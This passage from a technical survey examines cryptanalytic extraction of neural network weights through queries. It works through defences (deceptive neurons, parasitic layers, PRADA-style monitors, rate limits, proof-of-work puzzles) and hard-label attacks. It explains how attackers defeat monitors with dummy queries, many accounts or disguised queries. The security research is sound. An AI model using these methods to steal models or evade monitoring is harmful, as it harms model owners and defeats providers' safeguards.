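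All of this concerns a thief who already holds the weights, even the experiment that most resembles an attack through queries. In that experiment, Szentannai and colleagues generated a million random inputs and trained new networks to imitate the hidden layers of the modified one. The imitations reached at most 71% accuracy with 9 extra neurons and at most 17% with 18 or more. Training them required the hidden layers' outputs, which only someone who holds the network can see. A customer who sends queries sees only the final answers, where the deceptive neurons have already cancelled out.

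The fake neurons might not fool a determined thief who has the weights either. Szentannai and colleagues argue that finding them takes exponential time, because the thief has to guess which neurons cancel. A layer with 32 original and 12 extra neurons contains 946 pairs and about two trillion groups of 22. But the thief can avoid guessing, because the parts of a split neuron have proportional incoming weights, and so do the members of a deceptive pair. The thief can scale every neuron to a common form, collect those that match, and add up their outgoing weights. The split neurons then merge again, and the outgoing weights of the deceptive ones sum to zero.

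Yan and colleagues describe an algorithm for removing such neurons, although in their work the thief adds them. The thief's aim is to stop the owner from reading a watermark, a secret message the owner hid in the weights to prove ownership. All nine watermarked networks they tested performed exactly as well after the neurons were added. One image classifier scored 91.55% before and after. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% more neurons made the watermark unreadable. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers a server that keeps rearranging its weights, without changing the network's function, to confuse someone who is stealing them. The thief can undo this too, by putting the weights into a standard order.

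### Why an attacker who only sends queries is unaffected

Suppose the owner replaces a network f with a network f′ such that f′(x) = f(x) for every input x. The attacker's program sends the same first query to either network, because it has not yet received any answers, and it gets the same answer. Each later query depends only on the earlier answers, so it is also the same for both networks. If the program uses random numbers, this holds for each set of random numbers it might use. The attacker therefore finishes with the same result after the same number of queries, and any copy that is functionally equivalent to f is also functionally equivalent to f′.

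The proof makes no assumption about how the attack works, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also holds for an oracle that rounds its outputs or returns only hard labels, because both networks produce the same rounded numbers and labels.

The split neuron shows what happens in practice. At the critical point (1, 3), both parts switch at once, and the jump in the gradient is

3,000,008 · (0.75, −0.25) − 1,000,000 · (2.25, −0.75) = (6, −2).

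This is the vector that the attacker measured on the original network. The two parts share a single critical hyperplane, so the attacker records one neuron with the signature (1, −1/3). A deceptive pair produces a jump of 7 · (1, −1) − 7 · (1, −1) = (0, 0), so the output doesn't bend there and the search along a line misses it. If the owner deploys five neurons (two parts, one deceptive pair and the untouched second neuron), the attacker recovers the original two-neuron network.

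The same calculation applies to an example that Kurian and Aysu use to explain why similar neurons should resist extraction. In the example, two neurons have identical weights (a₁, a₂) and outgoing weights c₁ and c₂. The attacker computes the ratio (c₁a₂ + c₂a₂) / (c₁a₁ + c₂a₁), which equals the correct value, a₂/a₁, although Kurian and Aysu conclude that the attacker gets a wrong signature because the measurement mixes the two neurons. Neurons that are only similar do not merge in this way, so the example does not show how well they resist extraction.

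An owner can also add whole layers without changing the oracle's answers. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so applying a second ReLU to it has no effect: max(0, max(0, z)) = max(0, z). An owner could therefore insert a hundred layers that pass each value on unchanged.

### What the argument leaves open

The proof compares one program, with the same settings, on two networks. But an attacker who believes the first layer has five neurons may run the program with different settings from one who believes it has two. The usual program stops only when it has found one signature per neuron, so if it is set to find five and only two exist, it will never stop.

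However, the added neurons would protect the network only as long as the attacker relied on a wrong neuron count, and an attacker can avoid this by stopping when further critical points no longer produce new signatures. Chabanne and colleagues point out that the attack by Rolnick and Körding already did not require the number of neurons per layer. Attacks published in 2026 do not need the architecture either.

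Rounding error is another exception, because f′ equals f exactly only in exact arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 2,250,000 are about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart. When two such numbers cancel to leave 6, the result can be wrong by roughly that amount. This error could disturb sign recovery, where a typical step changes the output by only about 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic the gap is 0.25, large enough that it would spoil the owner's own predictions. Szentannai and colleagues did not study this effect. Rounding error adds a small amount of noise to the output, and an attacker could respond by taking larger steps.

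Added neurons make the attacker's task larger if they leave visible bends. If the owner gives the two parts of a split neuron slightly different biases, their shared hyperplane becomes two parallel ones, the function changes a little between them, and the attacker has to find and separate both. The number of critical points needed grows only slightly faster than the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons would slightly more than double the search. Additional layers could hinder the attacker more, because errors accumulate with depth and deep neurons are harder to measure.

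### Layers that alter the answers

Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, who worked at the French identity-technology company Idemia and at Télécom Paris, proposed adding "parasitic layers". The owner sends some of the values passing from one layer to the next through a small extra network, called a parasite. The parasite reproduces its input almost exactly, so the predictions hardly change. Each of its neurons adds a critical hyperplane that the attacker must tell apart from the real ones.

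The parasite is a convolutional network, in which each neuron looks at a small square window of its input and all the neurons in a channel share one set of weights, called a filter. In the experiments, it took 256 values, arranged as a 16 × 16 square, and passed them through four convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters, the first three with two channels each and the last with one. The parasite has only 300 weights, not counting biases, but about 1,800 neurons if every layer keeps the 16 × 16 format.

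Such a network learns to copy its input very easily, and this turns out to be a problem. Training can find two ways of copying that leave nothing for an attacker to trip over. One is to shift the values out of reach of the ReLU. For a value h between 0 and 1, the parasite can compute max(0, h + 10) − 10. This equals h, and the bend lies at h = −10, which never occurs. The other is to place the new bend right beside an old one. If h is itself the output of a ReLU, h = max(0, z), and the parasite subtracts a small positive number c before its own ReLU, the result is

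max(0, max(0, z) − c) = max(0, z − c).

The attacker sees one ordinary neuron with a slightly different bias. In both cases, the parasite is as hard to detect as an exact identity layer, or nearly so.

Chabanne and colleagues therefore train the parasite to compute the identity plus noise. They draw 256 random numbers 𝒩ᵢ from a normal distribution, typically with a standard deviation of 0.2, and train the parasite on 10,000 random inputs to turn each value xᵢ into xᵢ + 𝒩ᵢ. Because they draw the numbers only once, the finished network always gives the same answer to the same input, unlike a defence that adds fresh noise to each answer.

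Fixed noise is not enough either, because a parasite could learn to add a constant through its biases, which would only shift the existing hyperplanes. The defence therefore either removes the biases or keeps their overall size below 0.05. Without a bias, a neuron that receives only zeros outputs zero, so the parasite cannot add the same 𝒩ᵢ to every input. Instead, it approximates the shift by mixing in neighbouring values, which gives xᵢ + 𝒩*ᵢ(x), where the added term depends on the input.

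This mixing tilts the new hyperplanes. For example, a neuron that computes h₁ − 0.2h₂ switches along the line h₁ = 0.2h₂, which is parallel to neither h₁ = 0 nor h₂ = 0. Chabanne and colleagues conclude that the new hyperplanes intersect the old ones and cut the input space into different regions. In some versions they also add batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so many values stay close to the point where a ReLU switches.

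To support the design, they prove that two neurons are very unlikely to share a hyperplane when the parasite follows the first layer, provided that layer's weight vectors are linearly independent. The proof shows that the hyperplanes exist, but not how many extra queries or hours an attacker would need because of them.

### Testing the layers with adversarial examples

Chabanne and colleagues protected LeNet, a small convolutional network for recognising handwritten digits, and a variant of it with batch normalisation. They tested the defence by measuring how the parasite affected adversarial examples, rather than by trying to extract either network.

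They altered 200 digit images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the network's error. For each image, they started at ε = 0.05 and raised it in steps of 0.05 until the original network misclassified the image. Then they gave the altered images to the protected network and counted how many it classified correctly. They reasoned that the shortest route from one class to another depends on how the hyperplanes divide the input space, so a change in the adversarial examples indicates a change in that division.

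| Network and position of the parasite | Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Adversarial examples that stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, part of second layer | 0.2 | 98.78% | 98.69% | 24.5% |
| Variant, part of second layer | 0.2 | 99.11% | 99.15% | 12% |
| Variant, part of second layer, before the ReLU | 0.2 | 99.11% | 96.64% | 37.5% |
| Variant, three parasites around second layer | 0.2 | 99.11% | 98.89% | 43% |
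| Variant, whole first layer | 0.2 | 99.11% | 99.05% | 32% |
| Variant, whole first layer | 0.1 | 99.11% | 93.58% | 48% |
| Variant, whole first layer | 0.3 | 99.11% | 93.33% | 52% |

In the LeNet test, 49 of the 200 adversarial examples stopped working, and the network made nine more mistakes per 10,000 digits. The version that Chabanne and colleagues published in 2021 includes results for parasites covering the whole first layer, among them the largest losses of accuracy. A fall in accuracy from 99.11% to 93.33% means that the network makes more than seven times as many mistakes. More noise did not always cause a larger loss. With batch normalisation and small biases, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced accuracy by over five percentage points, while 0.2 hardly reduced it. An owner would therefore have to test each parasite before using it.

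These figures are weak evidence of protection against extraction. Because the researchers stopped at the first ε that worked, many of their adversarial examples probably lay just across the boundary between two classes. A small shift in that boundary is enough to make such an example fail, whether or not the network has become harder to extract. A second LeNet, trained from a different random start, would probably also resist some of the 200 examples, but it would be no harder to extract than the first. The test can show that the function has changed, which is necessary for any protection against queries, but it doesn't measure how much work extraction takes.

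Chabanne and colleagues wrote that they would like to run attacks such as that of Carlini and colleagues directly, but left this to later research. LeNet would have been an awkward target for a comparison, because in 2020 researchers had demonstrated the attack only on fully connected networks. Unless the attack could extract the unprotected network, its failure on the protected one would have been weak evidence that the defence worked.

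An attacker who knows about the parasite would treat it as part of the target. The protected network is still piecewise linear, and the attacker wants a copy of what the owner has deployed, including the small errors that the parasite introduces. In 2020, attackers often had to try every combination of the neurons' unknown signs. Each layer of the parasite has two channels of 256 neurons, but all the neurons in a channel share one filter, so they also share one unknown sign. An attacker who uses this fact has four combinations to try per layer instead of 2⁵¹², and only 300 filter weights to find in the whole parasite.

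The added depth may protect a network better than the added neurons. Four extra layers near the input would have kept Foerster and colleagues' 2024 program from extracting most of a target network, since it did not get through the fourth layer of a small one. Liu and colleagues have since repaired the method for deeper networks, so the advantage may not last.

### Later tests and swapped parasites

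Later research on extraction has largely ignored parasitic layers. Kurian and Aysu wrote in 2025 that nobody had developed a countermeasure against cryptanalytic extraction. Wu and colleagues discussed rounded outputs and hard labels in their November 2026 review of other defences, but not added neurons or layers. In the doctoral thesis *Software protections for artificial neural networks*, Guiga again judges fixed parasites by the change in adversarial examples.

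Chabanne and colleagues also suggested that a server could change which parasites it uses, and where it puts them, between queries. The only tests of swapping concern a different kind of attacker, one who measures a chip's electromagnetic emissions while it runs the network. Chabanne, Danger and colleagues (2021) simulated this attacker in *Parasite*. The attacker needs to know the exact values that enter the first layer, and a changing parasite at the entrance hides them. The target was MobileNetV2, an image classifier with an accuracy of 71.41%. With a single-layer parasite, the attacker's copy was 12.9% accurate at a noise level of 0.1, but as accurate as the original at a noise level of 0.01.

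Swapping would disrupt the standard query attack, because the attacker subtracts answers that differ by perhaps a billionth, and the outputs of two parasites would usually differ by far more. The proof about unchanged functions doesn't apply, because the oracle no longer computes a single function.

But the large disagreement could also help an attacker who adapts. Suppose the server chooses at random among ten parasites. The attacker sends an input several dozen times, receives up to ten different answers, and then does the same with a second input very close to the first. Two answers from the same parasite will be almost identical, while answers from different parasites will usually be much further apart, so the attacker can tell which answers came from the same parasite and work on one parasite at a time. The swapping would then multiply the number of queries without hiding the weights.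 If the server combined parasites at several places, the number of combinations would grow quickly and matching the answers would become much harder. No published experiment has tried either version.

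## Detecting the attack's queries or making them costly, 2019 to 2023

A provider can also leave the network unchanged and act on the queries. Cryptanalytic extraction needs a great many queries, and they look unusual, so the provider might recognise an attack early and block the account, or make each query slow enough that the attacker gives up. The main published defences of both kinds were tested only against attackers who train a substitute network, even though one appeared two years after Carlini and colleagues' attack. Their effect on an attacker who computes the weights has to be inferred from how they work.

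### What the provider would see

*Lecture 19* (Ozer and Yun, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, describes a line search that measures each slope from two inputs a tiny distance apart and keeps halving the interval in which the slope changes. The provider's log would therefore contain pairs of nearly identical inputs along one straight line, with the gaps between pairs repeatedly halving.

Each critical point then produces a dense cluster of about 3,100 queries. Extracting the 784-128-1 network took 2^21.5 (2,965,821) queries, which would be enough for about 950 clusters.

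A customer who wants handwritten postcodes read would not send queries like the attack's, but other honest customers might. A car's camera takes dozens of similar pictures as it approaches a road sign, and an engineer checking a model's sensitivity may change one input value at a time. A monitor therefore needs a threshold, and setting it to catch more attacks also produces more false alarms.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

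In *PRADA* (2018; published at a conference in 2019), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues proposed a monitor that checks how a client's queries relate to one another. The distance between two random points in a box approximately follows a normal distribution, and they expected the distances between an honest client's images to do the same. An attacker who generates inputs by taking steps of a fixed size would instead produce spikes at particular distances.

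For each new query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest stored query with the same predicted class. It stores only queries that are not too close to earlier ones, which saves memory. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²,

where d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order, d̄ is their mean and the aᵢ are constants derived from the normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ.

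Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA with a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier. It uses only the queries and their predicted classes, so the network's size matters little here. The table gives the number of queries each attacker had sent when PRADA raised the alarm.

| Classifier | δ | False alarms | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run |
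| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, excluding photo sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The false-alarm rate is per block of 50 honest queries. If the alarms were independent, a rate of 0.6% would mean that a customer who sent 1,000 queries a day set off an alarm on roughly one day in nine. Catching the T-RND attack on traffic signs required δ = 0.94, but PRADA then raised many false alarms on sequences of photographs taken while approaching a sign. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

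All four attacks train substitute models. The Tramèr attack is the closest to a cryptanalytic attack, because it sends 5,000 random inputs and then searches along lines for the boundaries between classes. PRADA raised no alarm during the random phase. Juuti and colleagues also used images of random pixels as examples of honest traffic, so a cryptanalytic attacker's random starting points would probably raise no alarm either.

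The clusters would probably trigger the alarm. Two random images of 784 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, are typically about 11 units apart, while queries in a cluster may be less than a thousandth of a unit apart. If half the recorded distances were near 11 and half near zero, W would be about 0.64, far below every threshold in the table. The alarm could come within a few hundred queries, before the attacker had finished measuring one neuron. An attacker training a substitute can still use the answers collected before an alarm, but a few hundred answers are almost useless to someone solving for weights. No published experiment has checked this calculation.

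Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who knows the test and its threshold would have to add between three and ten dummy queries for every useful one. The true number could be higher, because they used only favourable distances without constructing the queries, which proved difficult when they tried. Ten dummies per useful query would raise 2^21.5 queries to about 33 million, a constant-factor increase that would not stop a patient attacker.

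### Monitoring a client's whole history

PRADA is a form of stateful detection, in which the server keeps a record of each client's queries and judges the record as a whole. Its main overhead is memory, which Juuti and colleagues estimated at between 1 and 30 megabytes for a client who had sent 6,000 images. Some earlier monitors, built for decision trees, measured how much of the input space a client had covered, but an honest client may also cover much of it. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) says that VarDetect, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2021, gradually builds a collection of outlying queries and compares it with ordinary data.

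These monitors detect unusual queries, so they work poorly when an attacker's queries are ordinary. *D-ADD* (2025) describes PRADA as insensitive to attackers who query a classifier with natural images of other subjects. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three detectors on language models. Two recognised an attack that generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, but questions drawn from a fixed pool of ordinary ones mostly went undetected. This weakness matters less for the cryptanalytic extraction that researchers have demonstrated, because it depends on inputs no customer would normally send.

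A more general weakness is that each record covers only one account. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can circumvent PRADA, because no single account's query history then reveals the attack.

### Rate limits and multiple accounts

The simplest way to exploit the attack's appetite for queries is to cap them. If the attack needs Q queries and the provider allows r per account per day, an attacker with k accounts needs Q / (k · r) days. For the 784-128-1 network, with Q = 2^21.5, this gives:

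| Daily allowance per account | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.1 years | 297 days | 30 days |
| 10,000 | 297 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |

A limit of 1,000 queries a day would seriously hinder an attacker with one account, especially against deeper networks. At that rate, the 44 million queries that Foerster and colleagues needed for the third layer of a small digit network would take 120 years. But the limit would also block honest customers with large workloads, and an attacker could shorten the attack proportionally by using more accounts.

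*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts collected a language model's answers to train another model. At 1,000 queries each per day, that many accounts could send 2^21.5 queries in about three hours. The strength of a rate limit therefore depends on how well the provider can tell that several accounts belong to one customer, for example from payment details or network addresses.

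Khilar studied what a provider can do when those clues are missing, using real chat logs and simulated campaigns by 50 cooperating accounts. Monitoring each account separately caught almost nothing. Monitoring for groups of accounts with related queries caught the most recognisable campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. However, the cooperating accounts made up 14% to 50% of all monitored accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

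Khilar attributes these limits to honest customers, who also share topics and run the same scripts. A monitor can detect a campaign only when its accounts resemble one another more closely than those of any honest group in the same week. A team testing a model from several accounts triggered the alarm about as often as a thief did. Cryptanalytic queries differ from normal traffic much more than questions to a chatbot do, so they might be easier to group, but Khilar's experiments did not include them.

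### Charging for queries in computation

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed calibrated proof of work, in which a client must solve a puzzle before receiving a prediction, and the puzzle gets harder as the client's queries reveal more information. The scheme is meant to slow attackers down without blocking anyone or altering any answer.

The puzzle comes from HashCash, an algorithm that Bitcoin also uses. The server sends a string of characters, and the client must find an ending that makes the hash of the whole string start with k zeros. A hash function turns any text into random-looking bits, so each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The client needs 2ᵏ attempts on average, a number that doubles with each extra zero, while the server can check the solution with a single calculation.

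To set the difficulty, the provider needs an estimate of how much an answer reveals. Dziedzic and colleagues borrowed one from PATE, a method for protecting the privacy of training data. The owner divides the training data among many separate models, called teachers, and lets them vote on the label of each query. If the leading class gets n* votes and each other class i gets nᵢ, PATE adds random noise of size σ to the votes and estimates the chance that the leading class loses as

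½ Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ),

where the function erfc falls quickly from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows. For digits, they used 250 teachers and σ = 10. A vote of 130 to 120 gives a chance of about 0.24, while 150 to 100 gives 0.0002. The less the teachers agree, the higher the privacy cost of the query.

The server adds up each client's costs and compares the total with that expected from an honest client after the same number of queries. The puzzle's intended solving time doubles each time the gap widens by about 93 units.

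Dziedzic and colleagues tested eight attacks, all of which train substitute models. The results below are for a convolutional digit classifier with 431,080 parameters. The MixMatch attacker received only labels, while the other two received logits.

| Client | Inputs | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | Real digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
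| MixMatch | Real digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
| Knockoff | Unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| DataFree | Synthetic images | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% |

The scheme made the attacker who used unrelated photographs take almost 300 times as long. It barely slowed the MixMatch attacker, who made the most accurate copy, because that attacker's queries were the same as an honest client's.

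DataFree gives the best indication of how a cryptanalytic attack would fare, because it sends millions of nearly random inputs. At DataFree's average speed and added delay per query, 2^21.5 queries would take nearly five days instead of about six hours, which would slow an attacker but not stop one. The delay might also be shorter for a cryptanalytic attack, because PATE measures disagreement about labels, while the attacker learns from changes in slope, which need not occur where labels are disputed.

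An attacker could weaken the scheme further by using several accounts, because the puzzles become very hard only when one client accumulates a large gap. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that each account would still have to solve its own puzzles. They suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, whoever sends it, but leave this to later research.

### What observing queries can guarantee

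The evidence for the monitors described so far is experimental, and a better attack could defeat any of them. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asked whether a provider could ever prove that monitoring works. The paper covers any defence that tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches dishonest clients before they can reverse-engineer the model.

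Karchmer's main theorem shows that if a small decision tree can compute the model, no efficient defence of this kind can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and "small" means its size grows only as a fixed power of the number of input bits. The theorem depends on an unproven but widely used assumption about a problem called learning parity with noise.

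In that problem, someone holds a secret list of n bits. Each example is a random list of n bits and one answer bit, which shows whether the number of positions where both lists have a 1 is odd. A small share of the answers are wrong. Ozer and Yun explain that the fastest known method of finding the secret from random examples takes about 2^(n/log n) steps, which is infeasible for large n. Someone who can choose the queries needs only slightly more than n of them. They can send a list, then send it again with one bit flipped. Apart from the occasional error, the two answers differ exactly when the secret has a 1 in that position. As in the differential attack, pairs of nearly identical queries reveal the secret, and a monitor could easily spot them.

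Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, proved that a learner can keep this advantage while hiding it. They imagined a scientist whose experiments everyone can see, but who wants to be the only one to learn from them. In covert learning, an efficient observer who sees every query and answer learns no more than it could from some random examples. The learner disguises its queries so that they look random to anyone without its secret. An observer who could tell them from random queries could also solve the parity problem, which the assumption rules out. For decision trees, the proof needs a stronger form of the assumption, in which even algorithms that run somewhat faster than exponential time fail.

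They constructed such learners for noisy parities, for small decision trees, and for finding which parities of a few input bits a function most resembles. They noted that their result casts doubt on query monitoring, and Karchmer developed this observation into the theorem about defences.

Deep ReLU networks differ from these cases. The theorem concerns functions of bits, and it applies to a network only if a small decision tree could compute the same function. The covert learner also learns a good approximation, which need not match the original to eight decimal places. The disguise relies on the simple algebra of parities, and nobody has shown how to similarly hide the differential attack's closely spaced real-valued inputs.

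The disguised queries for decision trees also look like uniformly random bits, so they escape detection only where honest clients may send such inputs. Karchmer extended covert learning to some other distributions, but only those with independent bits, and only for functions that depend on very few of the bits. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so an image service could reject random noise without inconveniencing its customers.

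Karchmer also describes how a monitor could provide provable security. A model is safe if nobody can efficiently learn it from random examples and the monitor stops any client whose queries would reveal more than random examples do. But the provider must prove both conditions for that particular model.

Some deep ReLU networks do not need a monitor. Ozer and Yun point out that such a network can compute a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient attacker can distinguish from random ones, so no efficient attacker can steal it, whatever queries they make. A network trained to recognise images is unlikely to be either a pseudorandom function or a small decision tree, and whether monitoring can provably protect it remains an open question.

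## Returning only the predicted class, 2016 to 2026

A provider that cannot reliably recognise an attacker's queries can still reveal less in each answer. The simplest way is to return only the hard label, such as "dog" or "car", without scores. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues described omitting the scores as a natural countermeasure, but showed that harmful extraction attacks remained possible.

The defence looked much stronger against attackers who compute weights. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that four papers on attacks using raw outputs, from Jagielski and colleagues in 2019 to Canales-Martínez and colleagues in 2023, all describe hard labels as a defence. Those attacks measure how the slope of the output changes when a neuron switches. With hard labels, the output stays "dog" on both sides of a typical critical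 point, so every difference the attacker calculates there is zero. The label changes only at the decision boundary, where two classes have equal logits, and crossing it gives the attacker no information about any single neuron.

Counting bits is less reassuring for the defender. By Chen and colleagues' method, the 784-128-1 network holds about 6.4 million bits of secret information if each weight is a 64-bit number. A label with two possible values carries one bit, so 6.4 million labels could in principle contain all of it. That is only about twice as many queries as the 2020 attack made using raw outputs. Attackers lacked a way to choose the queries and work out the weights from the labels.

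### Following the decision boundary

A decision boundary is made of flat pieces, and it bends where a hidden neuron switches. The attacker can therefore look for bends in the boundary instead of bends in the output. To see how, take the two-neuron network from the worked example of the differential attack and add a third neuron and a constant:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − 2x₂) + 8.

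The oracle returns "yes" if f is positive and "no" otherwise. It returns yes at (−1, 0) and no at (−1, 6), so the boundary passes between them. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval, getting yes at (−1, 3), no at (−1, 4.5) and yes at (−1, 3.75). The search converges to (−1, 4), and after 40 queries the error is less than 10⁻¹¹. The same search with x₁ = 0 gives a second boundary point, (0, 3.5).

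A straight boundary would continue through (1, 3) and (2, 2.5). But the oracle returns yes at (2, 2.5) and just above and below it, so the boundary has bent away from this line. Two more searches find the boundary at (2, 4.25) and (3, 5.5). The line through these points meets the old line at (1, 3), where the neuron 3x₁ − x₂ switches.

One bend gives the attacker a single point on the neuron's critical line. The attacker starts again elsewhere and finds another bend at (−1, −3). The line through both bends is x₂ = 3x₁, so the neuron's weights are a multiple of (3, −1) and its bias is zero. The differential attack recovered the same signature from raw outputs.

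The other two neurons switch along x₁ + 2x₂ = −1 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, where the oracle always returns yes. They never bend the boundary, so the attacker cannot locate their critical lines. This does not matter for predicting labels here, because a copy in which both neurons switch along x₁ + 2x₂ = 0, with the constant changed from 8 to 7, gives the same label for every input.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into an attack on deep networks. With three inputs, two neighbouring pieces of the boundary meet along a line that lies in the neuron's critical plane. A second line, from another bend of the same neuron, is needed to determine the plane. Lines from different neurons almost never lie in a common plane, so the attacker can tell which bends come from the same neuron.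 The same method works with thousands of inputs, and in deeper layers once the attacker has recovered the layers before them.

The attacker uses most of the queries to find each piece's normal, the direction at right angles to it, which shows how the piece is tilted. This involves changing one input value slightly and searching, again by halving, for the change in another value that leads back to the boundary. The attacker repeats this for every input value, on both sides of every bend.

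Carlini and colleagues recover the signs by measuring distances. As with the neuron wiggle, a step has more effect on deeper layers when it is on the neuron's active side, so deeper neurons tend to reach their own switching points sooner on that side. The attacker walks along the boundary in both directions from a bend, ignores any bends that the recovered layers explain, and measures the distance to the next one. The shorter distance suggests the active side. By a rough calculation, deeper neurons should change 1.4 times as fast on the active side, but the measured ratio was about 1.2, so a single comparison is unreliable and the attacker takes a majority vote over many. For 99% confidence, the attacker needs about 100 bends if 65% of comparisons are correct, and about 1,000 if only 55% are.

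### From four neurons to 832

In 2024, Chen and colleagues published the first attack to achieve functionally equivalent extraction from labels alone, at least in theory. They kept the usual generous threat model except for access to raw outputs, and they considered only networks with a single output, so the oracle returned one of just two labels. They also had to relax the definition of equivalence. Multiplying the network's function f by any positive constant leaves every label unchanged, so the attacker cannot recover the scale of the output and aims instead for a copy that computes c · f(x) for some unknown positive c.

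Their attack measures flat pieces of the boundary and then works out which neurons were active on each. For n neurons in k hidden layers, the computation grows as n · 2^(n² + n + k). With two layers, this is about 17 million for four neurons, which is easy, but about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten, which is infeasible. None of their targets had more than four hidden neurons, so the largest, with about 100,000 parameters, must have had tens of thousands of inputs.

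Carlini and colleagues presented an attack at EUROCRYPT 2025 that they say needs a polynomial number of queries and a polynomial amount of computation. Their target classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and had 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons, a fourth of 64, and ten outputs. It had 935,370 parameters and an accuracy of 52%. They report extracting nearly one million parameters, but they ran the attack's steps separately and gave several steps information that an attacker would not have.

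| Step | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Finding bends and measuring normals | Computed the normals from the network's own weights, not through queries |
| Deciding which bends belong to the same neuron | Left this step out of the running time, and checked afterwards that the test works |
| Computing signatures | Ran this step in 64-bit arithmetic, assuming that all earlier layers were exact |
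| Recovering signs | Ran this step with the bends and normals supplied in advance |

With this help, the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine and were usually accurate to 18 bits or more. The signs took about eight and a half hours. All 832 were correct, although 13 neurons needed a second run because the vote was too close. Some neurons rarely switched on, and measuring all the weights connected to them took millions of bends in the later layers.

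The experiment is good evidence that the weights can be recovered from the shape of the decision boundary, but it does not show that an outsider with only labels could have extracted this network. Carlini and colleagues left a complete black-box attack to future work, and estimated that a simple version of the grouping step would take weeks.

They later added a complete attack on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, that network was artificial and untrained, with weight vectors at right angles to one another and biases that kept each neuron active for about half of the inputs. These properties make the signs much easier to find than in a trained network.

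### Neurons that almost never switch

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, disputed the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. The attacker needs at least two bends for each neuron, and a neuron causes a bend only where it switches between active and inactive. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker could find enough bends for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries. But if a neuron is inactive for only one random input in a billion, the attacker may need around a billion inputs to see it switch once.

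To see how common such neurons are, Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer, five on handwritten digits and five on pictures of clothing. They fed in inputs drawn from a normal distribution and recorded how often each neuron was active. For the most extreme neurons in each layer, the chance of seeing the rarer state fell roughly exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends in each network. Among neurons in the tenth layer, a neuron's share of the bends was proportional to the probability that it switched state between two random inputs.

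An attacker can leave out a neuron that is almost always inactive with little harm to the attack. Leaving out one that is almost always active, which Ito and colleagues call "persistent", causes errors in the next layer. They tested this by omitting a single persistent neuron from the ninth layer and trying to recover the tenth. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker cannot choose the target's width.

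Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that the ReLU does nothing to a neuron that is always active. Suppose such a neuron receives the inputs z and outputs w · z + b. A neuron in the next layer receives this value with weight v, along with the outputs h of the other neurons, and computes

u · h + v(w · z + b) + c = u · h + (vw) · z + constant.

The attacker already knows h and z for any input, so this is an ordinary neuron with a longer list of inputs. Its bends reveal u and vw together, and vw is a multiple of the missing weights. If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker recovers only combinations of their weights, but these are enough to build a copy without those neurons' ReLUs. In tests on digit networks with 1, 2 or 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, the recovered combinations matched the true ones to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸. The attacker has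 to compare three or four bends at a time instead of two, which makes grouping slower.

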